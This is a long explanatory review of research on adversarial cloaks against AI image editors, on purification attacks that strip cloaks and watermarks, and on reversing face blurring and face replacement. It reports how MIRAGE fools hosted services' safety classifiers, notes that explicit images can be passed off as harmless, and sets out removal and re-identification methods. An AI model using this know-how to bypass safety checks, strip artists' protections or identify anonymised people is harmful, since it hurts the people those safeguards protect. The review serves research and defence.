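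The hardened version uses expectation over transformation. At each step, the software averages the loss over the protected photo and four randomly altered copies of it (cropped, resized, rotated and compressed), so the perturbation has to work on all five. This helps a great deal against ordinary processing, but mostly when the perturbation is strong enough to distort the photo more. At ε = 16/255, the damage would probably be obvious to anyone who looked closely. Even at that strength, GridPure, which cleans the image with a diffusion model, restored about half of the edits. Outside teams have since attacked cloaks more aggressively.

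Grebe and colleagues also tested an attacker who repeats the same instruction on an unprocessed photo. Over five attempts, the attacker's success rate rose from 3.3% to 7.3% against VETO and from 31.3% to 51.7% against DeContext. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have reached about 15% and 85%. The actual rates are probably lower because some photos are much harder to edit than others.

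The cloak also worked on four close relatives of the model the owner used to compute it: a full-precision version of FLUX.2, a faster version, a version fine-tuned for a painting style, and a smaller model from the same family. Edits on these models succeeded 1% to 6% of the time, compared with 67% to 77% for unprotected images. Unrelated editors are harder to block. When the researchers computed the cloak on FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit together, at ε = 12/255, edits succeeded 2% of the time on FLUX.2 and 8% on FIBO-Edit, and LPIPS was 0.26.

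### Making the editor copy the photo

Abdel Magid and colleagues (October 2026) argue that DeContext pushes attention in the wrong direction. Attention weights must add up to 1, so attention taken from the source goes to the instruction and the unfinished output. The model can then follow the instruction more freely, replacing the real person with an invented one.

DeContext's protection depends on how the owner frames the photo. FLUX.1 Kontext divides a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 tokens. In one full-body photo, only 322 of these covered the person, and 49 covered her face. DeContext minimises an average over the whole image, so it can lower that average by suppressing attention to the background while the face stays readable to the editor.

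Their own method, Copying-as-Defense, tries to make each output token give all its attention to the source. For each output token, the loss is

(1 − m)²

where m is the share of attention that the token gives to the source. A token with m = 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total, and one with m = 0.3 adds 0.49, so the search can't ignore the few tokens that matter most. If the output attends to nothing except the source, the editor reproduces the photo instead of changing it. The researchers confirmed this by setting the weights by hand. When they used a black image as the source, the output turned black too.

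The tests used 50 images with 15 instructions each, at ε = 12/255. On full-body images, the cloak cut FLUX.1 Kontext's success rate from 82% to 5%, while DeContext cut it to 25%. On portraits, the rate was 16% with the cloak and 21% with DeContext. The results on FIBO-Edit were mixed. Copying cut the success rate for portraits from 80% to 18%, but 56% of edits to full-body images still succeeded, compared with 48% under an older kind of attack.

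The output isn't a faithful copy, either. The similarity score between the faces in the original portrait and FLUX.1 Kontext's output fell from 0.91 to 0.33. This hardly matters for protection, since a garbled copy harms nobody. A more serious gap is that Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't test the cloak after compression, resizing or purification, which VETO's results suggest could undo much of its effect. They also didn't compare it with VETO.

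Both methods work better than DeContext while increasing the editor's total attention to the source, since VETO's entropy also rises with that total. This counts against DeContext, because an editor that pays more attention to the source is easier to mislead with it.

### Blocking only the harmful edits

Cloaks normally interfere with every edit. TarPro is meant to block sexual and violent edits while letting others through. It relies on the fact that a harmful instruction often consists of a harmless one plus an addition, such as a request for a new background that also asks for nudity. If g is the editor, the loss is

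‖g(x + δ, harmful) − g(x, harmless)‖² + 0.1·‖g(x + δ, harmless) − g(x, harmless)‖²

The first term is small when the editor ignores the harmful addition, and the second is small when harmless edits come out as usual. Shen, Quan and colleagues trained a neural network to produce the perturbation instead of adjusting the pixels directly.

TarPro was tested at ε = 8/255 on AI-generated portraits with the editors InstructPix2Pix, MagicBrush and HQ-Edit. It cut the share of harmful requests that produced sexual or violent content from 47–51% to 9–11%. PhotoGuard was less reliable and raised the share on HQ-Edit to about 85%. TarPro also changed harmless edits less than PhotoGuard did, though the LPIPS distance from the normal edit was still 0.26 to 0.34. TarPro reportedly kept most of its effect after four clean-up methods, including JPEG compression.

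These results have two limits. An automatic safety checker counted the harmful images. The three editors are older designs that don't read the source image as reference tokens, so the results may not apply to FLUX.2.

Blocking only some kinds of edits is also a flawed goal. An instruction to put a woman in handcuffs outside a courthouse contains no nudity or gore, so TarPro isn't designed to block it. The photo's owner gains little from letting harmless edits through, because she can edit her own unprotected original. Allowing them mainly benefits other people who want to edit the posted copy, some of whom may be the people she is worried about.

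### Getting a hosted service to refuse

VETO and the other attention cloaks require an editor's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar et al., 2026) found that existing cloaks barely affected these companies' editors. PhotoGuard stopped 7% of edits by GPT-Image, 11% by Gemini and 2% by Grok.

MIRAGE targets the safety check that these services run on an uploaded image before editing it. If the check wrongly flags the photo, the service refuses the request, whatever the instruction. MIRAGE changes the photo so that eight public models, most of them relatives of CLIP, place it close to sexually explicit images and captions. It relies on the same change also fooling the services' private safety checks. Zhang and colleagues used the same weakness in reverse, to pass explicit images off as harmless. To find the change, the software tests both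 the whole photo and small patches of it, because most of the models work at low resolution and would otherwise miss fine detail. This takes about 15 minutes for a 1,024 × 1,024 image.

MIRAGE was tested on 148 images, each paired with a harmless instruction, at a perturbation size of ε = 16/255. GPT-Image refused 100% of them, Grok 94% and Gemini 88.5%. A simpler perturbation, aimed at OpenAI's public moderation service, led to refusals for at most 4% of the images, so the services would not have refused most of these requests anyway. With MIRAGE, all three services also refused every photo in a set of 48 photos of people. Smaller perturbations were less reliable. At ε = 4/255, the refusal rates were 50% for GPT-Image, 23% for Grok and 17% for Gemini.

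Nasery and colleagues used the 48 photos to test two kinds of attacker. A weak attacker can use only ordinary image processing, and a strong one can also run open models. The table shows how often each service still refused the photo.

| What the attacker does before uploading | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary processing (lowest of nine results) | 73% | 77% | 75% |
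| Regenerates the photo with an open model | 56% | 65% | 78% |
| Uses public models to reverse the perturbation | 8% | 11% | 6% |

MIRAGE withstands ordinary processing much better than the faint version of VETO, and resizing and JPEG compression had no effect on it. Its perturbation is four times as large and, like the hardened VETO, it runs its search on randomly altered copies. It offers little protection against an attacker who knows the method. Counting the edits that got through but were spoiled raises the share of failed edits to 48% for GPT-Image, but it stays below 15% for the other two editors. An attacker can also avoid the safety check by using an open-weight editor.

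### What a false refusal costs the owner

The downside for the owner is harder to judge, because Nasery and colleagues didn't measure it. She can still edit her own photo if she keeps the original. But MIRAGE makes an ordinary picture look sexually explicit to software, and platforms use similar software to screen uploads. A platform might remove her market photo or hold it for review, and someone who posts many cloaked photos might get warnings on her account. Before recommending MIRAGE to the public, researchers should find out how often major platforms reject the cloaked photos.

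The protection could also disappear without notice. Nasery and colleagues argue that companies would rather refuse too many requests than too few, because a harmful image hurts them more than an annoyed customer. That preference could change if so many people cloaked their photos that services began refusing many innocent requests. A company could then retrain its safety check on cloaked photos, which would remove the protection from every copy already online. The results for Grok changed considerably between early and mid-June 2026, possibly because of an unannounced update.

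### Matching the cloak to the attacker

The attacker chooses the editor after the owner has chosen the cloak, so the gaps in coverage matter as much as the success rates.

| Cloak | What the owner needs | Where it gives little or no protection |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, EditShield | The editor's encoder | Hosted editors with private encoders |
| Glaze, Mist, Nightshade, Anti-DreamBooth | A model like the one the attacker will train | Most edits made from one photo without training |
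| DeContext, VETO, Copying-as-Defense | The weights of the editor | Hosted editors and unrelated open ones |
| TarPro | The weights of the editor | Harmful edits without sexual or violent content |
| MIRAGE | Public image models | Open-weight editors that run without checks |

VETO suits a photo owner worried about someone with a powerful computer and an open-weight editor, while MIRAGE suits one worried about a casual user of a commercial app. Most owners can't know which kind of person will try to edit their photos.

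Nasery and colleagues tried combining MIRAGE with a PhotoGuard-style loss for one open editor. They showed examples in which the hosted services refused the photo and the open editor produced poor results, but gave no success rates. The photo's owner would still have to guess which open editor an attacker might use, and both effects would have to fit within the same limit of a few levels of change per pixel.

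## Can generative models strip protective perturbations?

Generative models can usually strip protective perturbations. Between 2024 and 2026, several teams ran cloaked images through generative models and removed most of the protection, often without knowing which cloak the owner had used. The main exceptions were perturbations strong enough to see and signals hidden in the coarse parts of a picture.

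### Why rebuilding a photo removes a cloak

Researchers call the removal of a cloak purification, a technique that began as a defence. DiffPure, from 2022, protects image classifiers against optimised pixel attacks by regenerating each image. This defence often failed because attackers could study the purifier and design attacks that survived it. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) points out that cloaks reverse the roles, because the owner has to publish the perturbation before anyone chooses a purifier.

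The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) introduced earlier explains much of the effect. Suppose each component of a picture, from broad shapes to fine texture, varies between photos along a bell curve, and the model has learned how widely. Once noise covers the picture, the model's best guess at the clean version keeps this share of any pattern in a component:

SNR / (1 + SNR)

If the SNR is 100, as it might be for a broad shape, the model keeps 99% of the pattern. If it is 0.01, as it might be for the weave of a sleeve, the model keeps 1%. Many cloaks consist mostly of fine components, so the model removes most of the perturbation. Real models also use relationships between components, so they can remove some patterns that this simplified formula would keep.

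The noising step also shrinks the photo's fine detail by the same factor as the cloak, and the model replaces what is lost with generated texture. More noise removes more of both, so an attacker who adds too much gets a clean picture of someone slightly different. *GLEAN* (2024) mentions that the Glaze team raised this loss of quality in reply to two such attacks.

Kim, Nam and colleagues also describe an ideal purifier, which would look for the most natural image near the cloaked one, x̂:

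purify(x̂) = the y with the highest p(y), among all y with ‖y − x̂‖∞ ≤ ε

Here p(y) is how likely y is as a natural image. The original photo always lies inside this search area, because the cloak changed no pixel value by more than ε. The attacker can therefore limit the search using the same bound that keeps the cloak hard to see. A cloak can survive this search only if the cloaked photo is at least as natural as the original. Real models are not ideal purifiers, but they come closer as they learn more about what photos look like.

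### Imitating artists from cloaked work

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, the three best-known tools for preventing style imitation. They cloaked 18 works by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the cloaked works, both untreated and after each of four treatments. Three of the treatments needed only ordinary tools: random noise, DiffPure, and Noisy Upscaling, which combines added noise with upscaling. The fourth was more complex and needed the model's weights.

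For each of ten prompts, five online workers compared an image from a model trained on an artist's cloaked work with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. The success rate is the share of votes for the first model's image. A rate of 50% means the cloak made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it protected the artist well.

Noisy Upscaling had a median success rate above 40% against each protection tool, and the more complex method did no better. It succeeded about equally often with historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), whereas the Glaze team had argued that an earlier purification method, IMPRESS, worked mainly on famous artists whose styles the base model had already learned.

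Glaze lost much of its effect even before anyone tried to remove it. Workers preferred the imitation from Glazed art 30% of the time, although the Glaze team's own evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences between their fine-tuning script and the Glaze team's, and an artist can't control which script a forger uses.

Each artist's rate for one tool and treatment is based on 50 votes, so chance alone could move it by about 7 points, which makes 42% for a single artist hard to distinguish from 50%. The averages are still below 50%, which suggests that the cloaks kept a small effect. The gap closed when the forger could use the best of the four treatments for each prompt, but this comparison favours the forger because the model trained on unprotected art had only one attempt.

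The judges were not artists, since most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to take part. Their judgments are still useful, because a forger who fools ordinary customers can hurt an artist's sales. The cloaks protected some artists much better than others. The better-protected artists were mostly those whom the model imitated badly even from unprotected work, and the tools gave artists no way to check whether they were among them.

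Later versions of Mist and Glaze (2.0) failed against the same methods. Glaze 2.1 was designed specifically to counter them, but it can't protect works that artists had already posted with an older version.

### Learning what a cloak looks like

The ordinary treatments in that study handle a cloak as noise of unknown shape. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to recognise the shape. Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge. Both are free, so an attacker can cloak any number of pictures and compare each one with its original.

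Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how LightShed works. An autoencoder learns to ignore what a picture shows and to output only an estimate of the perturbation, δ̂. The software then measures how varied the values in this estimate are by their entropy, the same measure that VETO uses for attention. For an uncloaked picture the estimate should be almost blank. If every value is 0, the entropy is 0. If the values spread evenly over eight levels, it is 3 bits. Above a chosen threshold, the software treats the picture as cloaked and subtracts the estimate from it:

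x_clean = x − δ̂

Subtraction doesn't rebuild the whole picture, so in principle it loses less detail than regeneration. The result depends on how accurate the estimate of the perturbation is, though, because any errors stay in the picture.

LightShed identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. Martin and colleagues found that Glaze and Nightshade perturbations have a regular structure that follows the picture's content, which helps explain why a network can learn them. Using both tools on the same picture made the perturbation easier to detect.

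Good detection can help forgers, but a company that wanted to respect artists' wishes could also use it to leave their pictures out of its training data. According to the LightShed project page, the team shares its code only on request and for research, but Foerster and colleagues have published the method.

### Ordinary editors, used as they are

In February 2026, Pleimling and colleagues argued that attackers no longer need specialised tools. They gave protected images to ordinary image-to-image models with a short, generic instruction, without adapting the models to any protection. They tested four open models (Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1) and OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator.

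The eight case studies covered six protections, three of them watermarks. One of the protections, SIREN, marks an artist's pictures so that the mark reappears in the output of any model trained on them. The table shows one main result for each protection, with the earlier attack that Pleimling and colleagues used for comparison.

| Protection | What the score counts | No attack | Earlier attack | Ordinary model |
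|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Faces reconstructed as the right person | 0% | 63% | 78% |
| Mist | Generated images with the right style in a classifier's top three | 1% | 48% | 75% |
| SIREN | Generated images traced to the artist's pictures | 100% | 59% | 2% |
| PRC watermark | Images with a detectable mark | 100% | 31% | 26% |
| Tree-Ring watermark | Images with a detectable mark | 100% | 96% | 68% |
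| VINE watermark | Images with a detectable mark | 100% | 98% | 88% |

An attacker wants high scores in the first two rows and low scores in the rest. The ordinary model beat the earlier attack every time, but by varying margins. UnGANable was a weak cloak to begin with, since the earlier attack on it was a simple blur. The Mist result comes from 19 Van Gogh paintings, and the classifier ranked the correct style first for only 4% of the generated images. The watermark rows can't be compared with one another because the detectors allowed different false positive rates, from 1 in 100 for Tree-Ring to 1 in 100,000 for PRC.

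For UnGANable and the other protections tested without a specialised competing attack, Pleimling and colleagues reported the best result from eight wordings of the instruction. With Stable Diffusion 3, the UnGANable score ranged from 63% to 78% across these wordings and averaged 69%. The headline figures therefore apply to an attacker who can try several times and recognise the best result. That is realistic for faces, but less so for a watermark whose detector is private.

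VINE resisted removal best because it places its signal in the coarse components of the picture, which a generative model changes less. But it also concentrates the signal near the edges, so trimming away less than 1% of the picture cut detection to 7%. Cropping changed the Tree-Ring result too. When the attacker could also crop, a specialised tool called UnMarker left 18% of the marks detectable, compared with 56% for GPT-4o.

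### Did people prefer the cleaned images?

The remaining two case studies compared the ordinary models with Noisy Upscaling and LightShed in a user study. Pleimling and colleagues cloaked 100 cat photos with Mist, then taught Stable Diffusion what the cats looked like from groups of five photos, using both the cloaked photos and the results of each removal method. Fifteen people compared the generated images with images made from unprotected photos, with three people judging each pair.

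People rated more than 80% of the GPT-4o images as better pictures of a cat than the images from unprotected photos. In a second study, six people compared pairs of images on the same question, and GPT-4o beat Noisy Upscaling and LightShed in 87% to 100% of pairs. People preferred the images from unprotected photos to LightShed's more than 85% of the time, so LightShed did much worse than its near-perfect detection of Nightshade might suggest.

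The study is less informative about FLUX.1. People showed no significant preference between images made from unprotected photos and images made from cloaked photos that FLUX.1 had cleaned, but they also showed none when the cloak was left on. Either Mist did too little visible harm for its removal to show, or the sample was too small to reveal the harm. The 100 pairs covered five conditions, or about 20 each if the team divided them evenly.

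GPT-4o's success also shows that attackers can benefit from invented detail. The model redrew the photos as cleaner pictures of cats rather than simply restoring them. Invented detail is less useful to an attacker who needs a particular woman's face or a particular painter's brushwork.

### Do stronger models remove more?

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that generative models do strip protective perturbations. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model, left 88% of the PRC watermarks detectable, while the three newer open models left between 0% and 26%. When GPT-4o processed pictures on which FLUX.1 had failed to remove the watermark, the combined share still detectable fell from 26% to 6%.

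Among the newer models, SDXL removed every PRC mark and FLUX.1 did not, although FLUX.1 has nearly twice as many parameters. But FLUX.1 changed the pictures less, with a typical pixel error of about 10 levels, compared with 16 for SDXL. The advantage of a better model may be partly that it keeps more of the picture while removing the protection.

Training a purifier on matched pairs of protected and unprotected images also helped less than switching models. It raised SDXL's score against UnGANable from 64% to 70%, while Stable Diffusion 3 reached 78% without extra training. An attacker who saves a photo and waits for a better editor may therefore do as well as one who builds a special tool now. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results probably understate what current editors can do.

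### A cloak designed to survive the attack

Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build protections that take the attack into account. UnGANable computes its cloak in many small steps, and they passed the image through SDXL after each one so that the next step would start from the purified image. They tested this on 17 faces whose protection the attack had already defeated, and only three of the new cloaks survived. The search stopped improving after about four steps, while the ordinary version kept improving. After a similar change to SIREN, the attack still cut traceability from 99% to zero.

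This is a warning to designers, but it doesn't prove that a resistant cloak is impossible, because the team tried only two protections and one simple way of adding the purifier to the search. The hardened version of VETO gained resistance to ordinary processing with a similar approach. Regeneration is harder to plan for because each run produces a different picture and the owner has to guess which model the attacker will use.

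### When the attacker uses a different model

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied the owner's guess about which model an editor will use. They computed cloaks with six methods, including PhotoGuard and Mist, for the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ε at 16/255. They then edited the cloaked photos with that model and others, across 2,100 editing tasks.

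The six cloaks disrupted Stable Diffusion 2.0 almost as much as version 1.5, the model they targeted. But five unrelated editors, including ChatGPT and Gemini, edited cloaked pictures about as well as clean ones. The evidence for these five is example pictures rather than success rates, but it agrees with Nasery and colleagues' finding that PhotoGuard barely affected hosted services.

A different model can also clean the photo first. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues built a purifier called EditorClean by fine-tuning a FLUX.1 model to remove random noise that they had added to about 2,000 ordinary pictures. The training data included no cloaked images, and training took about four hours on a consumer graphics card.

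The table shows how much Stable Diffusion 1.5 edits of a cloaked photo differed from edits of the same photo without the cloak, measured by LPIPS. The last row shows the effect of each treatment on uncloaked photos.

| Cloak | No treatment | JPEG compression | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Mist | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| AdvDM | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| SDS | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
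| AdvPaint | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| None | 0 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

EditorClean changes the edits by 0.26 even on uncloaked photos, because it alters the photo slightly and the editor then produces a different result. This side effect accounts for almost all of the remaining difference for AdvPaint, DiffusionGuard and SDS, so little of their cloaks is left. PhotoGuard and Mist kept some effect, but they were also the most visible cloaks. At ε = 8/255, which is still visible in some photos, EditorClean brought the difference for all six cloaks to between 0.26 and 0.27, the same as for uncloaked photos.

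The remaining differences for PhotoGuard and Mist are weak evidence of protection because LPIPS doesn't measure whether an edit succeeded. In all six cases, the purified photo was also closer to the original than the cloaked photo was.

Purification also defeated protection against fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on photos protected with PhotoGuard generated the intended subject in 24% of its images. When EditorClean processed the photos first, the figure rose to 61%, compared with 59% for photos that were never protected.

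Cloaks could be weakened even when the owner had chosen the right editor in advance. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues recomputed PhotoGuard, Mist and AdvDM for Step1X-Edit, a newer editor with a different design. The cloaks disrupted its edits, but EditorClean roughly halved the disruption, from 0.34–0.42 to 0.17–0.20. An attacker needs only one model that the cloak doesn't affect to produce a clean copy, which then works in any editor, including the one the owner planned for.

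An attacker may not need a separate cleaning step. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) presents an image encoder trained to withstand small perturbations. This encoder reconstructed photos protected with PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze far better than the standard encoder did. A developer who adopted such an encoder to make an editor more reliable would unintentionally weaken these protections.

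However, some perturbations withstand purification better than others. The strongest versions of VETO and MIRAGE kept much of their effect after regeneration in their developers' own tests. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues did not test either method.

### BlurGuard's reply

BlurGuard starts from the observation that cloaks are easy for a purifier to pick out because their detail is too fine. In natural photos, a pattern's power falls roughly with the square of its fineness, so detail ten times finer has about a hundredth of the power. A cloak that adds about the same power at every scale therefore stands out in the fine texture, though it is faint among the broad shapes.

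BlurGuard therefore blurs the perturbation, not the photo. Software divides the picture into regions, such as a face, a coat and the sky, and chooses how much to blur the perturbation in each. It then searches for a perturbation that lowers

L_cloak + 10·max_b |log(P_b(x + δ) / P_b(x))|

L_cloak is the loss of an existing cloak, normally PhotoGuard's encoder version. P_b is the power of the picture's detail at scale b. If the perturbation doubles the power at any one scale, the second part of the formula is at least 10 × 0.69, however well the other scales match. This penalty pushes the perturbation towards patterns the photo could plausibly contain.

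Kim, Nam and colleagues tested BlurGuard with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 80 photos, at ε = 16/255. They applied seven purifiers separately, including JPEG compression, Noisy Upscaling, IMPRESS, DiffPure and GridPure, and scored each photo using the one that left it least protected. They measured protection with FID, which rises as two sets of images differ more, so a higher score means the perturbation disrupted the edits more.

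| Cloak | FID before purification | FID after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 202 | 92 | 45.6% |
| AdvDM | 256 | 98 | 38.5% |
| Mist | 234 | 91 | 38.9% |
| SDS | 189 | 92 | 48.4% |
| BlurGuard | 116 | 108 | 92.9% |

The 92.9% figure overstates BlurGuard's strength because BlurGuard caused much less disruption before purification. Its lead over the next best cloak after purification, which matters more against an attacker, is about 10%. FID is also unreliable for small sets of images, so Pleimling and colleagues used another measure in a test of 500 images.

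Other tests favor BlurGuard more strongly. When the editor repainted the surroundings of a face, edits of BlurGuard-protected photos differed from edits of unprotected ones by an LPIPS of 0.45 after purification, compared with 0.34 for the next best cloaks. Adding BlurGuard's blurring to Mist raised Mist's FID after purification from 91 to 138. In the test with 80 photos, BlurGuard was also less visible than the other cloaks, with an LPIPS of 0.21 compared with 0.30 to 0.36.

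BlurGuard's advantage shrinks with newer models and fainter perturbations. When the researchers recomputed every cloak for FLUX.1, it scored 85 after purification, and the others scored 80 to 84. At ε = 8/255 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, BlurGuard scored 84 and AdvDM scored 83.

Kim, Nam and colleagues tested editing with several versions of Stable Diffusion, the instruction-following editor InstructPix2Pix, and the original FLUX.1 model, which starts from a noisy copy of the photo. They didn't test editors that read the photo as reference tokens, such as FLUX.1 Kontext or FLUX.2, or hosted services such as ChatGPT. Their seven purifiers didn't include LightShed or an ordinary editor instructed to clean the image.

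Neither Pleimling and colleagues nor Zhao, Zhai and colleagues tested their 2026 attacks on BlurGuard. VINE's resistance to ordinary editors is a hint in BlurGuard's favour, since both methods avoid the finest detail. A fair test would run EditorClean and a current hosted editor on images protected with both BlurGuard and Mist, and count the successful edits.

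## Does blurring, replacing or cloaking a face keep the person unrecognised?

Blurring often fails to hide a person's identity from someone with suitable software. Replacing the face with an invented one works much better, although many replacement tools leave hidden traces of the real face that a trained model can find. Cloaks designed to prevent face recognition, as opposed to those that disrupt editing, began to fail on newer recognisers within a year of their release.

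### How software recognises a face

A face recogniser turns a picture of a face into an embedding, and it learns to give similar embeddings to photos of the same person. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *iFADIT*, use a common recogniser called ArcFace, whose embeddings have 512 numbers. Software usually compares two embeddings by cosine similarity. If each embedding has length 1, this is

cos(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

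Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. The woman at the market stall gets (0.6, 0.8) in one photo and (0.8, 0.6) in another, so the similarity between the photos is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A stranger at (0.8, −0.6) has a similarity of 0 to her first photo. With a threshold of 0.5, the software matches her two photos and rejects the stranger.

As in the watermark tests, researchers fix the rate of false alarms, here called the false accept rate, which is the share of pairs of different people that the software wrongly matches. They then report the share of pairs showing the same person that it accepts at that setting. *Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models* (Labarbarie, Itier and Puech, 2025) set the false accept rate at 0.1%, and ArcFace accepted 99% of same-person pairs of ordinary photos. A search through a million strangers at that setting would still return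 about 1,000 wrong people, so large searches need a lower rate.

Another measure, the re-identification rate, is the share of anonymised faces that a recogniser matches to the right person in a collection. In a collection of 300 people, random guessing would be right 0.3% of the time.

### What a blur leaves behind

Pixelation replaces each block of pixels with its average colour. Reducing a 224 × 224 face to a 16 × 16 grid cuts the image from 150,528 numbers to 768. Telling eight billion people apart takes only 33 bits, which five of those numbers could hold. Most of the 768 numbers describe lighting, pose and other things that don't identify anyone, but a few could still carry enough information to identify the person.

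Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which weakens fine detail but doesn't always erase it. If a blur shrinks a pattern from 20 brightness levels to 2, the pattern is still larger than the error from rounding to whole levels, so software can amplify it. If the blur shrinks the pattern to 0.02 levels, it is lost in the rounding.

Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022), in *Fantômas*, tested how well software can reverse face anonymisation. They applied 15 anonymisation techniques to celebrity photos and trained a neural network on clear and anonymised photos of 4,500 people. They then used the network to restore anonymised photos of 300 other people, and used standard face recognition systems to compare the results with different, clear photos of the same 300. The systems identified the right person 49% of the time on average across the 15 techniques.

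Todt and colleagues describe 11 of the 15 techniques they tested as at least partly reversible. The 11 include two that only shuffle the picture, one of which they added as an easy test case, and Fawkes, a cloak that isn't meant to hide a face from people. But blurring, pixelation, random noise and a black bar over the eyes were also partly reversible.

The attacker in this test only needed to be able to run a technique on other photos, without knowing how it worked. If a platform blurs faces automatically, anyone could do this by uploading pictures and saving the results. Training on computer-generated faces also worked for most techniques. Training on the wrong technique, or on a blur of a different strength, worked less well.

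A mathematical privacy guarantee didn't always protect the face. Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of the input can affect the output. DP Snow offers a form of this guarantee by turning a share of the pixels grey, half of them in this test. However, it protects only individual pixels, and a face is still recognisable from the others. The network reversed DP Snow almost perfectly.

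### Recovering a face or inventing one

Todt and colleagues distinguish inversion from reconstruction. Inversion undoes the anonymisation, so it can restore a shuffled picture almost exactly. Reconstruction fills in missing parts using what faces have in common, for example by giving a hidden eye the colour of the visible one.

Reconstruction can produce a sharp face that belongs to nobody in the picture, because many different faces shrink to nearly the same 16 × 16 grid and a generative model picks a likely one. Todt and colleagues therefore judged the attack by whether recognisers could identify the person, not by how good the restored picture looked. For faces with a bar over the eyes, a recogniser given covered reference photos did better on the covered photos than on the restored ones. Todt and colleagues suggest that wrongly invented detail harms recognition more than missing detail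 does.

Someone who asks a modern image editor to sharpen a blurred face will probably get a convincing portrait, but it may resemble an uninvolved stranger. That error protects the person in the photo but could harm the stranger.

*Fantômas* used a deliberately simple network, and Todt and colleagues expect that a more advanced one might do better. Their results therefore probably understate how much identifying information remains in a blurred face.

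### Testing against an attacker who knows the method

Many earlier studies of face anonymisation reported much stronger protection. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) attribute this to how researchers tested it. Most used a recogniser trained on ordinary photos, which assumes the attacker doesn't know the picture has been altered. If a tool cuts every face into blocks and shuffles them the same way each time, an ordinary recogniser fails and the tool seems effective, but anyone who works out the order can put the face back together.

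Hanisch and colleagues tested ten techniques on 1,000 celebrities. Standard recognisers named the right person less than 30% of the time for every technique except Fawkes, even with anonymised reference photos. The researchers then retrained ArcFace from the start on anonymised photos of 9,000 other people. It named the right person more than 60% of the time from blurred photos. Only three of the ten techniques still kept it below 30%:

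- CIAGAN, which replaces the face with a generated one
- k-Same-Pixel, which averages the face with similar ones
- DP Samp, which rebuilds the picture from a small sample of its pixels

The researchers chose settings where recognition was initially low, so that any improvement would be visible. The ranking of the techniques therefore means little, but the jump in recognition for blurring is strong evidence that the usual test is too easy.

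That list omits DeepPrivacy, which erases the face and generates a new one in the gap. The restoration attack in *Fantômas* identified no more than 15% of the faces DeepPrivacy had replaced. The two results are compatible because a restoration attack tries to rebuild the missing face, whereas a retrained recogniser can use anything left in the picture, perhaps the hair or head shape. It may therefore identify someone whose face cannot be restored.

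Recognition also improved when Hanisch and colleagues reduced the number of people in the test, by more than the better odds of guessing could explain. It improved further when they picked people who were easy to tell apart, meaning those whose own photos had similar embeddings that lay far from everyone else's. Most researchers test on large collections, where almost everyone closely resembles someone else. Someone trying to identify the woman at the stall may already know which market it was and have only 20 stallholders to choose from, so a rate measured on thousands of celebrities understates her risk of being recognised.

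In the later test framework *SEBA* (2024), the attacker knows the technique and its settings but not any secret used with it. This is a sensible minimum to assume, since a blur is easy to spot and the software that made it is often public.

### Replacing the face

Tools such as DeepPrivacy erase the face before generating a new one, so the generator never receives the original. This is good for privacy, but the new face often has a different expression or looks in another direction. Newer tools alter the real face instead, which preserves more of the original picture.

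Kung, Varanka and colleagues (2025), in *NullFace*, do this with an ordinary diffusion model and no extra training. The software works out the noise from which the model would have produced the photo, then denoises it again while steering away from the real person. At each of these steps it combines two estimates of the noise:

λ·ε(x, −e) + (1 − λ)·ε(x, ∅)

Here x is the partly denoised picture, e is the embedding of the real face, −e is e with every sign reversed, and ∅ means no identity. With λ = 10, the software takes ten times the first estimate and subtracts nine times the second, which exaggerates the difference between them. A higher λ hides the person better but eventually makes the picture look unnatural.

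After anonymisation with NullFace, the recogniser AdaFace re-identified 0.2% of 4,852 faces in one collection, or about ten people, and 0.3% of 4,722 in another. The rates for five other tools ranged from 0.1% to 14%. FALCO, which had the lowest rate, changed gaze direction much more than NullFace did.

These results are excellent against an ordinary recogniser, but Hanisch and colleagues consider that kind of attacker too weak. The main paper includes no attempt to reconstruct the original faces. Reversing the embedding also follows a fixed rule, so a fair test would include an informed attacker, who might exploit the rule by looking for the person least like the new face.

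Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026), in *HYDRO*, ran a stronger test on other tools. They assumed that an attacker had many original photos paired with a tool's anonymised versions. For each tool, they trained a separate network on such pairs to turn a replaced face back into the original. The table shows how often recognisers then found the right person, averaged over five of them.

| Tool | Found at a false accept rate of 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
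|---|---|---|
| FIT | 100% | 97% |
| G2Face | 100% | 89% |
| FIVA | 94% | 72% |
| RiDDLE | 47% | 17% |
| HYDRO without its noise step | 97% | 77% |
| HYDRO | 8% | 2% |

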